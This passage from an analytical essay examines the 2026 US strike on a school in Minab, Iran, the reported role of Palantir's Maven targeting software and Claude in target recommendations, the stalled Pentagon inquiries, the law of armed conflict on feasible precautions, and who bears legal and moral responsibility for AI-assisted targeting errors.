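No public evidence shows that Maven recommended the school or the base, though the Pentagon used the system widely. Klare reports that US officials relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many, but the similar totals don't show that the school was among the targets Claude suggested.

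But people had probably put the base on the target list years before. Maven may have displayed that entry, moved it up a ranking or matched it to a missile, and a reporter could reasonably describe any of these as suggesting a target. If the software raised the site's priority, investigators would need to ask why. If it only displayed an existing entry, it did no more than a spreadsheet would have done. In June 2026 Amnesty International USA complained that there was still no further information on AI's role in the decision. It added that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted not knowing whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

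The evidence that staff expected a warning from Maven is better, although it comes from unnamed officials through one news organisation. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, some Central Command personnel thought the system would flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

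Both sides could be telling the truth. Palantir may never have promised such a check, and staff may have assumed that a system able to combine so many sources would flag conflicts between them. If so, each side left the check to the other. A Maven warning might not have saved the school, because, according to CNN, commanders had already bypassed a warning about old intelligence.

The third claim, that speed displaced checking, has the most support. Bloomberg's sources described hours of work shrinking to minutes, and CNN's described a rush to provide target lists. But leaders, not the software, decided how many targets to strike on the first day, and they could have used the time Maven saved to re-vet old entries. Without Maven, they might have struck fewer targets, or struck just as many and skipped the same checks. Long before Maven existed, NATO planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade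 because of a similar database error.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. His explanation fits Minab better than a rogue algorithm does, because the false assumption was at least ten years old and the opening of the war left less time to challenge it.

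### The inquiries

Analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third and last stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to Cohen, whose sources called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

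A US official told CNN that the formal inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at once. Another of CNN's sources said they could have run together. The agency oversees the database that contained the error, which is a good reason to keep it out of the formal inquiry. But the third stage isn't designed to assign fault, and its findings could have helped commanders avoid relying on other outdated records while they were still bombing Iran.

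The sources suggested another motive. They said senior leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command didn't want a repeat of 2025, when the agency produced a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The agency's director later lost his job. The sources also said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it.

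The general submitted an initial report to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Cooper, told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end" and that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which is the closest the military has come to a public admission. Officials attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. That explanation is plausible given the history of the database, but the command under investigation has held the findings since April.

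Lawmakers demanded the report again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November (story covered in Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, and Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. It has not announced any discipline either. By contrast, after the August 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details of the operation in less than a month.

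The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached its conclusion first. On 17 September it announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, as AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, quotes the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

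"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's reasoning still matters for anyone who relies on a database, because the mission did not accept an outdated target record as an excuse. It found the school "clearly identifiable" and concluded that the failure to update the record "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible.

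### Changes to Maven and to Central Command's procedures

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

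The new features show that Palantir could build such a check within about seven months, and that the military wanted one. Lewis thinks armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. Erfan goes too far in treating the new features as an admission that Maven had a gap, because a company can add a function that it never claimed to provide.

Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a barracks, a person has to change the entry, or the next planner will find the same mistake. The changes will also make little difference if commanders can dismiss Maven's flags for the sake of speed, as CNN's sources say they dismissed warnings in February. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a test of how many stale records the new version finds, how many false alarms it raises or how often staff override it.

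### The check that would have stopped the strike

The most useful check would have been for an analyst to look at a dated image of each building and ask whether the armed forces still used it. At Minab, the analyst would have seen a separate entrance, a dividing wall and a playground. Images from 2018 or 2019 would have been enough, so the analyst would not have had to wait for a new one. A web search might also have identified the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

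None of the reporting covers how long this check takes. If one team needs ten minutes per target, as in the earlier example of the ammunition depot, fifty teams could check all 1,000 first-day targets in 3 hours 20 minutes, and ten teams could do it in 16 hours 40 minutes. Either would fit into the 24 to 48 hours in which people normally review targets before a strike.

Checking the Minab record would have been well worthwhile under the expected-value rule. With the depot's figures, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above about 0.6%. The record was about ten years out of date. Even if only 1% of such buildings change use each year, the rate used earlier for runways, the chance that a ten-year-old entry is wrong is almost 10%.

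The missiles reached Minab more than an hour and a half after the first bombs fell on Tehran. By then the teachers knew that the war had begun, and the base presumably did too. The best objection to a delay, that surprise matters on the first day of a war and waiting lets the enemy leave, is therefore weaker here than it may be for a strike on a headquarters in the opening minutes. The campaign wasn't short of time later, either. By July, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

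Commanders would also have had to make the check compulsory, since they had bypassed a warning that called for much the same check. Under a rule that a building stays on the list only if someone has confirmed its current use, checking the school would have taken about ten minutes. If the teams had run out of time, planners could have moved that building to the second day and still struck the rest of the base on the first.

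## What the law requires before an attack

A ten-minute check of the school in Minab would have been good practice, but whether it was also a legal duty depends largely on what counts as "feasible". The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning checks and protective steps that are practicable in the circumstances. It doesn't specify how long a check should take, and it has no separate rules for targets that software recommends.

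### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks that has become a school is therefore a civilian object, even if the target database still lists it as a barracks. It could become a lawful target again only if it were currently being used for military purposes.

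Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio, and the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a death toll alone can't show whether a campaign was lawful. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. Some of those deaths may have come from lawful attacks, and an attack can be unlawful even if it misses and kills nobody. Outdated records also undermine the proportionality test, because planners who think a school is a barracks won't expect children to die there.

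Precautions are the steps that put the other two principles into practice. IIHL (2021), a paper for a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, divides Article 57 of the Protocol into seven duties. The right-hand column shows how each duty applies to a staff that uses AI.

| Duty in Article 57 | Example for a staff using AI |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Keep target records up to date between wars |
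| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | Look at the dated evidence behind a nomination |
| Take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods | Use a smaller bomb, or strike when the street is empty |
| Refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm | Estimate who will be there at the planned hour |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | Keep a way to recall an order that software has already sent |
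| Give effective warning, unless circumstances do not permit | Tell residents to leave before a strike on a nearby depot |
| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Ask to see the options that the software ranked lower |

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the officers who assemble a target list as well as the commander who signs it. The duty to cancel continues after approval and also applies to the people carrying out the attack. A drone crew that sees a playground has to stop, even if headquarters has approved the strike.

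### When there is doubt

The Protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If they are unsure whether the enemy is using a school, a house or a place of worship for military purposes, they must presume that it isn't.

Almost every target involves some doubt, so it matters how much doubt is needed for the rules to apply. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applied only to "substantial doubt" that remained after a commander had assessed the information. It added that the rule did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

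Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the usual idea that commanders must reach the same level of certainty before every attack, because armed forces don't choose targets that way. This is a problem for software that flags everything above a fixed score. A score of 0.8 might justify firing at a vehicle that seems about to launch a missile, but the same score for an apartment building leaves a one in five chance of bombing people's homes, even if the software is well calibrated. If the attack isn't urgent, the commander should gather more information first.

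### Countries outside the treaty

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel didn't sign it. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules states follow because they accept them as legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the rules on conducting hostilities exist mainly in the Protocol and "in parallel" in customary law, which applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, links the basic duty of precaution to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

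Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement on the first findings about Minab, lists the duties under customary law that applied in that war. Attackers had to do everything feasible to verify that targets were military, and had to cancel or suspend an attack if it became apparent that a target was not. Human Rights Watch concluded that US forces had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, but interprets some details differently. For years the Pentagon's position in its Law of War Manual was that customary law did not include a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brought the American position much closer to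 the Protocol's, although lawyers can still disagree about how strong that information must be.

The United States defines military objectives more broadly than many other countries do. It includes some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities whose revenue funds it, while those countries require a closer link to the fighting. Software that ranks targets for a coalition could therefore list a refinery that one ally considers a lawful target and another does not.

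### Who chose the deadline?

In an article for the ICRC's journal, Queguiner reviews the precautions in Article 57 and considers how the word "feasible" limits them. The most widely used definition comes from a 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined. It defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking account of all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

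The time available is one of the circumstances that affect how much checking the law requires before an attack. If an enemy missile crew leaves a commander only three minutes to act, nobody thinks the law requires a ten-minute check. It's harder to say what the law requires when the attacker's own leaders set the deadline.

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 buildings on its target list, ten review teams and an order to attack in six hours. If each check takes one team 20 minutes, the teams can check 180 buildings. The staff can truthfully say that they had no time to check the other 820.

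In its June briefing for UN talks, Human Rights Watch rejects this excuse when armed forces have deliberately shortened the time for decisions. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, similarly argue that when an attacker speeds up attacks without first understanding where civilians are, this raises the question of whether it took precautions at all.

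The wording of Article 57 partly supports this view. The duty to verify covers people who plan attacks, and setting the timetable is part of planning. The duty of constant care covers military operations in general, so it begins before anyone approves a particular strike. The duties also apply to each attack separately, so a commander who can check only 180 buildings could strike those and leave the other 820 until someone has checked them.

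The definition of "feasible" also includes military considerations, and speed can be a legitimate one. Hitting all of an enemy's air defences in the first hour may save aircrews and shorten the war, whereas striking a few each day gives the enemy time to move the rest. No rule requires a force to slow its attacks to the pace of its slowest reviewers. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal accepted that commanders need some discretion over which resources to use and how to use them. The committee wasn't discussing AI or self-imposed deadlines, but its reasoning suggests that courts should be reluctant to decide afterwards how a campaign should have been fought.

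Both arguments have force, but the second justifies haste only for targets where striking sooner brings some advantage. If 40 of the 820 unchecked buildings contain air defence radars, the commander may have good reason to strike those within six hours on weaker evidence. That reason doesn't extend to the other 780, which are warehouses and offices that will still be there tomorrow. A commander who wants to rely on surprise should have to explain what would be lost by waiting to strike each type of target, rather than pointing to the deadline for the whole list.

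### Do faster tools raise the standard?

Software may make practicable some checks that were impracticable by hand, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that this "can raise, rather than lower" the standard for judging an attack. A staff with software that can compare new and old images of a building in seconds will find it hard to justify skipping the comparison.

The Pentagon's own claims strengthen this argument. Shoker and Dorsey describe a report in which the department told Congress that its civilian protection centre had added a "civilian environment layer" to Maven and developed an AI assistant. The tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, a 20-minute check would take 36 seconds, and the ten teams in the example could check all 1,000 buildings in an hour. But nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures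 time rather than accuracy. The centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

Feasibility has always depended on what a force has. A drone overhead, for example, lets a unit look behind a wall. An army could object that this penalises it for buying better equipment, since an enemy without the software would face a lower standard. But both have the same duty to do what is practicable, and better equipment makes more things practicable.

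A better objection is that having a tool doesn't make it useful. A program that misses half of all schools may give reviewers false confidence, and one that flags every building will waste their time. The standard should therefore rise only as far as the tool works in the conditions where the force is using it. The same limit applies to armies that want to rely on AI to meet their duties. Article 57 doesn't mention human judgment, and one could read it as requiring a certain analysis, no matter who or what performs it. Even on that reading, the army would need evidence that the software performs the analysis well.

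### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A well-known early case concerned Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the Finnmark charge because the danger had looked urgent to him when he gave the order.

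This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it doesn't excuse them for failing to look for information. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal used the standard of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". Britain's declaration on the Protocol refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders.

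A warning that reached a commander is plainly available information, even if the commander ignored it and it didn't identify which record was wrong.

Records that nobody retrieved are more difficult. The table applies the idea of reasonable use to four cases.

| Information | Was it available? |
|---|---|
| A warning in the commander's messages | Yes |
| A recent image that staff could open in a minute | Yes, unless they had no minute to spare |
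| A school's public website | Probably, if someone had time for a basic search |
| A note in a tool that target staff could not access | Probably not to the approving officer, but it was to the organisation |

In the last case, it matters whose conduct a court is examining. An officer on a night shift can't find a note in a system they don't know about, but senior leaders have years to get the systems connected. The committee that reviewed the NATO campaign thought commanders had to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. On that view, a court may excuse the person who relied on a badly organised database but not the people responsible for it.

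Military lawyers have reason to worry that, after a disaster, almost any information looks as if it could have been found beforehand. Investigators who start with the name of the school can find the decisive note in minutes, but before the strike it was one of millions. A fairer test would be whether a sensible search for that kind of target would have included the source. For a fixed building with an old record, such a search would include a recent image, but not necessarily every analyst's notes from the past decade, unless software could search them all at once.

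The same test applies to what commanders know about their software. A reasonable commander who has been told that a model performs badly in the desert would give its labels less weight there.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States also has a policy on autonomy in weapons, separate from the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

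The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it sets out a review process for autonomous weapons instead of banning them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but that description is stricter than the directive's wording.

The directive probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because it expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Target-cueing software built into a weapon can be covered as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a headquarters program that gives similar advice normally would not be. The law of armed conflict still applies to the people who act on that advice.

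In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should also treat the software that directs weapons as a weapon system. But their proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it might still leave out a program whose recommendations always go to a person for approval. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill goes further by covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

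President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. While the update was pending, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one.

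Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Senate committee's bill would adopt the directive's phrase about human judgment and is meant to make it more concrete, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require operator supervision, ways to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help a court determine what information was available. The bill largely follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) also makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable.

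The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the House and Senate bills on 8 December. The drafts show what each committee wanted, but only the version that becomes law will bind the Pentagon.

### International commitments

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, lists the American phrase about human judgment alongside two other policy phrases that Australia's partners use. All three are based on the same law. The United States tried to build wider agreement with its 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration clearly covers decision support systems. It calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, but it isn't legally binding.

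UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan finds broad agreement that existing law applies to AI-enabled weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using force. She thinks governments find it easier to affirm these principles than to apply them. The negotiating group's mandate ran until 2026, and a review conference was due that November to consider what should follow. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force by late 2026, and such a treaty might not cover software that only advises a commander. Separate UN discussions cover military AI more broadly.

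### Two decisions under the same rules

Suppose Maven identifies a building as an enemy barracks. The record is six years old, there is no sign that the building will be more dangerous tomorrow, and checking it against a recent image would take 20 minutes. Using the earlier illustrative figures for a building occupied by a military unit, confidence in the record would now be about 50%.

The commander has to order the check because it is practicable, it has a real chance of changing the decision, and waiting would do almost no harm. Skipping it would breach the duty to verify even if the building turned out to be a barracks, because that duty concerns what the attacker does before the strike.

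If the image shows a playground and no sign of military use, the commander must cancel the strike. If it shows only a roof, the commander doesn't know who is inside and should ask for other evidence or take the building off the day's list. If it shows soldiers unloading ammunition, the building is a lawful target, but the staff still have to consider the neighbours, the weapon and the time of day.

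Now suppose a drone is filming a launcher as its crew raises a missile that could fire in three minutes. The enemy has set this deadline, and the 20-minute check is no longer feasible. The commander can still have a second person look at the video, ask whether anyone is nearby, compare the location with the no-strike list and choose a weapon with a smaller blast. There is less need to check past records because the evidence is only seconds old.

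If a missile launcher is beside a block of flats, the commander has to weigh the likely civilian deaths against the advantage of stopping the missile. Stopping a missile aimed at a crowded base may justify more risk to civilians than stopping one that air defences will almost certainly intercept. If a bus pulls up after the commander approves the strike, the crew must reconsider. If the expected harm has become excessive, they must divert the weapon if they still can.

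The answer can change again if the launcher fires its missile before the strike. The launcher is still a lawful target, but destroying it can no longer stop that missile. If the drone can follow the launcher away from the flats, the commander may have time for a safer attack.

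## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

A commander who hits a school will probably face an inquiry even after checking carefully, but will probably never face one for skipping a required check if the strike happens to hit a barracks. The form of accountability that applies then determines whether anyone goes to prison, loses a command or pays compensation.

| Form | Who can be held to account | What an accuser has to show | What an AI recommendation changes |
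|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed | The person could have known better and acted differently | More people contribute, and each knows less about the whole |
| Criminal guilt | An individual | A criminal act with intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness | A confident recommendation makes an honest mistake more plausible |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A duty the person knew or should have known of, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it | Nobody may have written down the duty to check the software |
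| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation | Very little |
| Supplier liability | A company | A broken contract, or a defect or undisclosed danger that caused harm | Secret data and shared control make the cause hard to trace |

### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and prosecutors normally have to prove both intent and knowledge. An officer who bombs a school because a database lists it as a barracks meant to hit that building, but not a school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that such an error falls well short of a war crime if nobody in the targeting chain knew about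 the school. It can still violate the principle of distinction, although the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful.

The court would also struggle to hear the Minab case. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court could proceed only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and Washington could veto a referral.

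Just Security considers military discipline more realistic. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But a specific person must have had the duty and failed to perform it. That is difficult to prove when an analyst recorded a change in one tool, another office ran the target database and nobody had connected the two. It is also harder to show that an officer was derelict in not checking the date of the evidence behind a Maven symbol if no order requires that check, a gap armed forces can fix by writing the order.

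### Recklessness and wilful blindness

An officer who ignores a warning can be more culpable than one who makes an honest mistake. The table shows how an officer's state of mind affects the likely result when a strike hits a school with no military use.

| What the officer thought | Legal term | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Believed it was a barracks after a sensible check | Reasonable mistake | No punishment, though the state may owe compensation |
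| Believed it was a barracks but skipped a required check | Negligence | Discipline, possibly a court-martial |
| Knew there was a serious risk that it was civilian and struck anyway | Recklessness | A war crime in some courts |
| Strongly suspected it was a school and avoided finding out | Wilful blindness | Many courts treat this as knowledge |
| Knew it was a school | Intent and knowledge | A war crime |

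Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly interpreted the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness. According to Lawfare's analysis of Minab, individuals who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo accepts that failing to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue the targeting staff hadn't at least accepted the risk.

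Bo's argument about evidence is sound, but her conclusion about Minab is too strong for the facts known in March. People who trust a bad record may never realise they are taking a risk. CNN's later report of a bypassed warning makes recklessness more plausible, but a prosecutor would still need to show how serious the commanders thought the risk was. Proving wilful blindness would require further evidence, such as an order not to open the new images until after the strike.

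Suppose tests show that 2% of an AI system's nominations are civilian buildings, and a commander approves 1,000 of them without further checks. If the errors are independent, the commander should expect to attack about 20 civilian buildings, and the chance of attacking none is less than one in 500 million. Yet each individual attack has a 98% chance of hitting a military building. Criminal courts normally judge one attack at a time, so knowing the error rate probably wouldn't prove an intention to attack civilians. It would be strong evidence that the commander should have ordered more checks, which also gives leaders a reason not to measure the error rate.

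The legal scholar Antonio Coco argues that courts should consider automation bias when judging the people who operate these systems. An operator affected by it may never become aware of the risk. That weakens a case of recklessness against the operator, but it may strengthen one against a superior who left the procedure unchanged despite having test results that showed reviewers missed most errors.

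### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine looks like a way to hold commanders liable when they relied on bad software.

Command responsibility fits AI-assisted decisions awkwardly because it depends on a subordinate's crime. If analysts honestly believed that a school was a barracks, they probably committed no war crime, in which case their commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro explains that a subordinate must have committed every element of an underlying crime. She adds that commanders control people differently from weapons, so a machine can't simply take the subordinate's place. A commander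 who personally approves a strike is still directly responsible for that decision.

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be liable for a subordinate's crime if they "should have known" about it, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes. Civilian superiors must have known of the crime or "consciously disregarded" clear information about it. A general can therefore be liable on weaker evidence than a defence minister can, but neither is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility unless a subordinate committed a crime. Just Security instead describes the stricter civilian test as the one for commanders.

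Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the doctrine by treating decision support systems such as Lavender as "digital subordinates". They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Their proposal would stop commanders from escaping responsibility by blaming software. But software can't form criminal intent, so a court would have to drop the intent requirement of the underlying crime or find the intent in a person. When a tool only recommends, it would be simpler to examine the people who set the threshold, accepted the error rate and approved the strike.

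### The responsibility gap and its critics

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He held that people can fairly be blamed for a machine's behaviour only if they control it, which requires some ability to predict it. Since nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning, he concluded that some of what it does cannot fairly be blamed on anyone.

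Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses a target badly. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, so blaming them seems unfair. The commander sent the weapon but didn't control which target it picked. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

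Critics reply that people can be responsible for relying on something unpredictable. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for letting it loose. Likewise, leaders decide whether to buy a system, where to use it and how much to check it. RUSI argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for errors that harm civilians, even when software struck a target without an explicit human decision.

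The responsibility gap is much narrower when the software only recommends, because a person makes the choice that Sparrow's weapon would make. In their example of the unarmed man, Wood and Rebera hold the user responsible for what happens next because the user can check the video. If the user has no video or only 20 seconds, some of the responsibility moves to whoever designed the job that way.

Some cases will still leave nobody to punish. A strike may kill a family even though a developer disclosed a weakness, a tester measured it and a commander checked carefully. Human mistakes leave the same accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, accepts this but argues that governments shouldn't treat the gap as inevitable. It adds that autonomous weapons work alongside decision support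 systems, which makes it hard to compare human and machine errors cleanly.

Punishment is only part of accountability. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci identified four responsibility gaps. One is that the public can't get an explanation from officials. An opaque recommendation can easily make this worse, even when everyone knows who approved it. The paper also offers a proof that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under certain formal conditions. But a headquarters can't use the proof as an excuse if it can avoid those conditions, for example by giving someone the evidence and time to check a recommendation before an attack.

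### Blaming the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, worries that the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame when an automated system fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in the conditions they faced.

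Decision support systems can easily produce this result. Officials can truthfully say that a captain approved the target, and leave out that the captain had a score but no original images, and 200 more nominations to review. The captain may still be partly to blame, because an officer who has good reason to doubt a target and the power to refuse it should refuse. A fair division of blame depends on what each person could have found out and changed.

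*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would place accountability partly with the military unit, through controls and norms for the whole team of people and machines. This reflects how headquarters work and may protect a junior officer from carrying all the blame. But if the whole unit is responsible, no member may feel obliged to make a particular check, so the unit still needs to assign that check to someone.

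### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American mistakes suggest that serious punishment is unlikely. At Kunduz in October 2015, an AC-130 gunship killed 42 people at a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The crew had been looking for a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. When they entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, so they chose the hospital, a nearby building that seemed to match a verbal description of the target.

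Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that their actions were not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary action. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received reprimands, six received formal counselling letters and two had to retrain. None faced a criminal trial. Médecins Sans Frontières said the penalties were too light for the deaths caused and asked for an independent inquiry.

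A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, including seven children. US forces had followed his car for about eight hours and believed it carried a bomb. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and poor communication. A careful review of the video afterwards showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

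Elish's theory predicts that someone near the controls will take the blame. This partly fits Kunduz but not Kabul, where Said described a failure of the whole process and no individual was punished. An inquiry that blames "overreliance on AI" could easily end the same way. Even if it is right about the cause, it should also say who allowed staff to rely on the software and what they knew about its errors.

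### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the action. A government that broke its obligations can't avoid responsibility by blaming Maven or a contractor.

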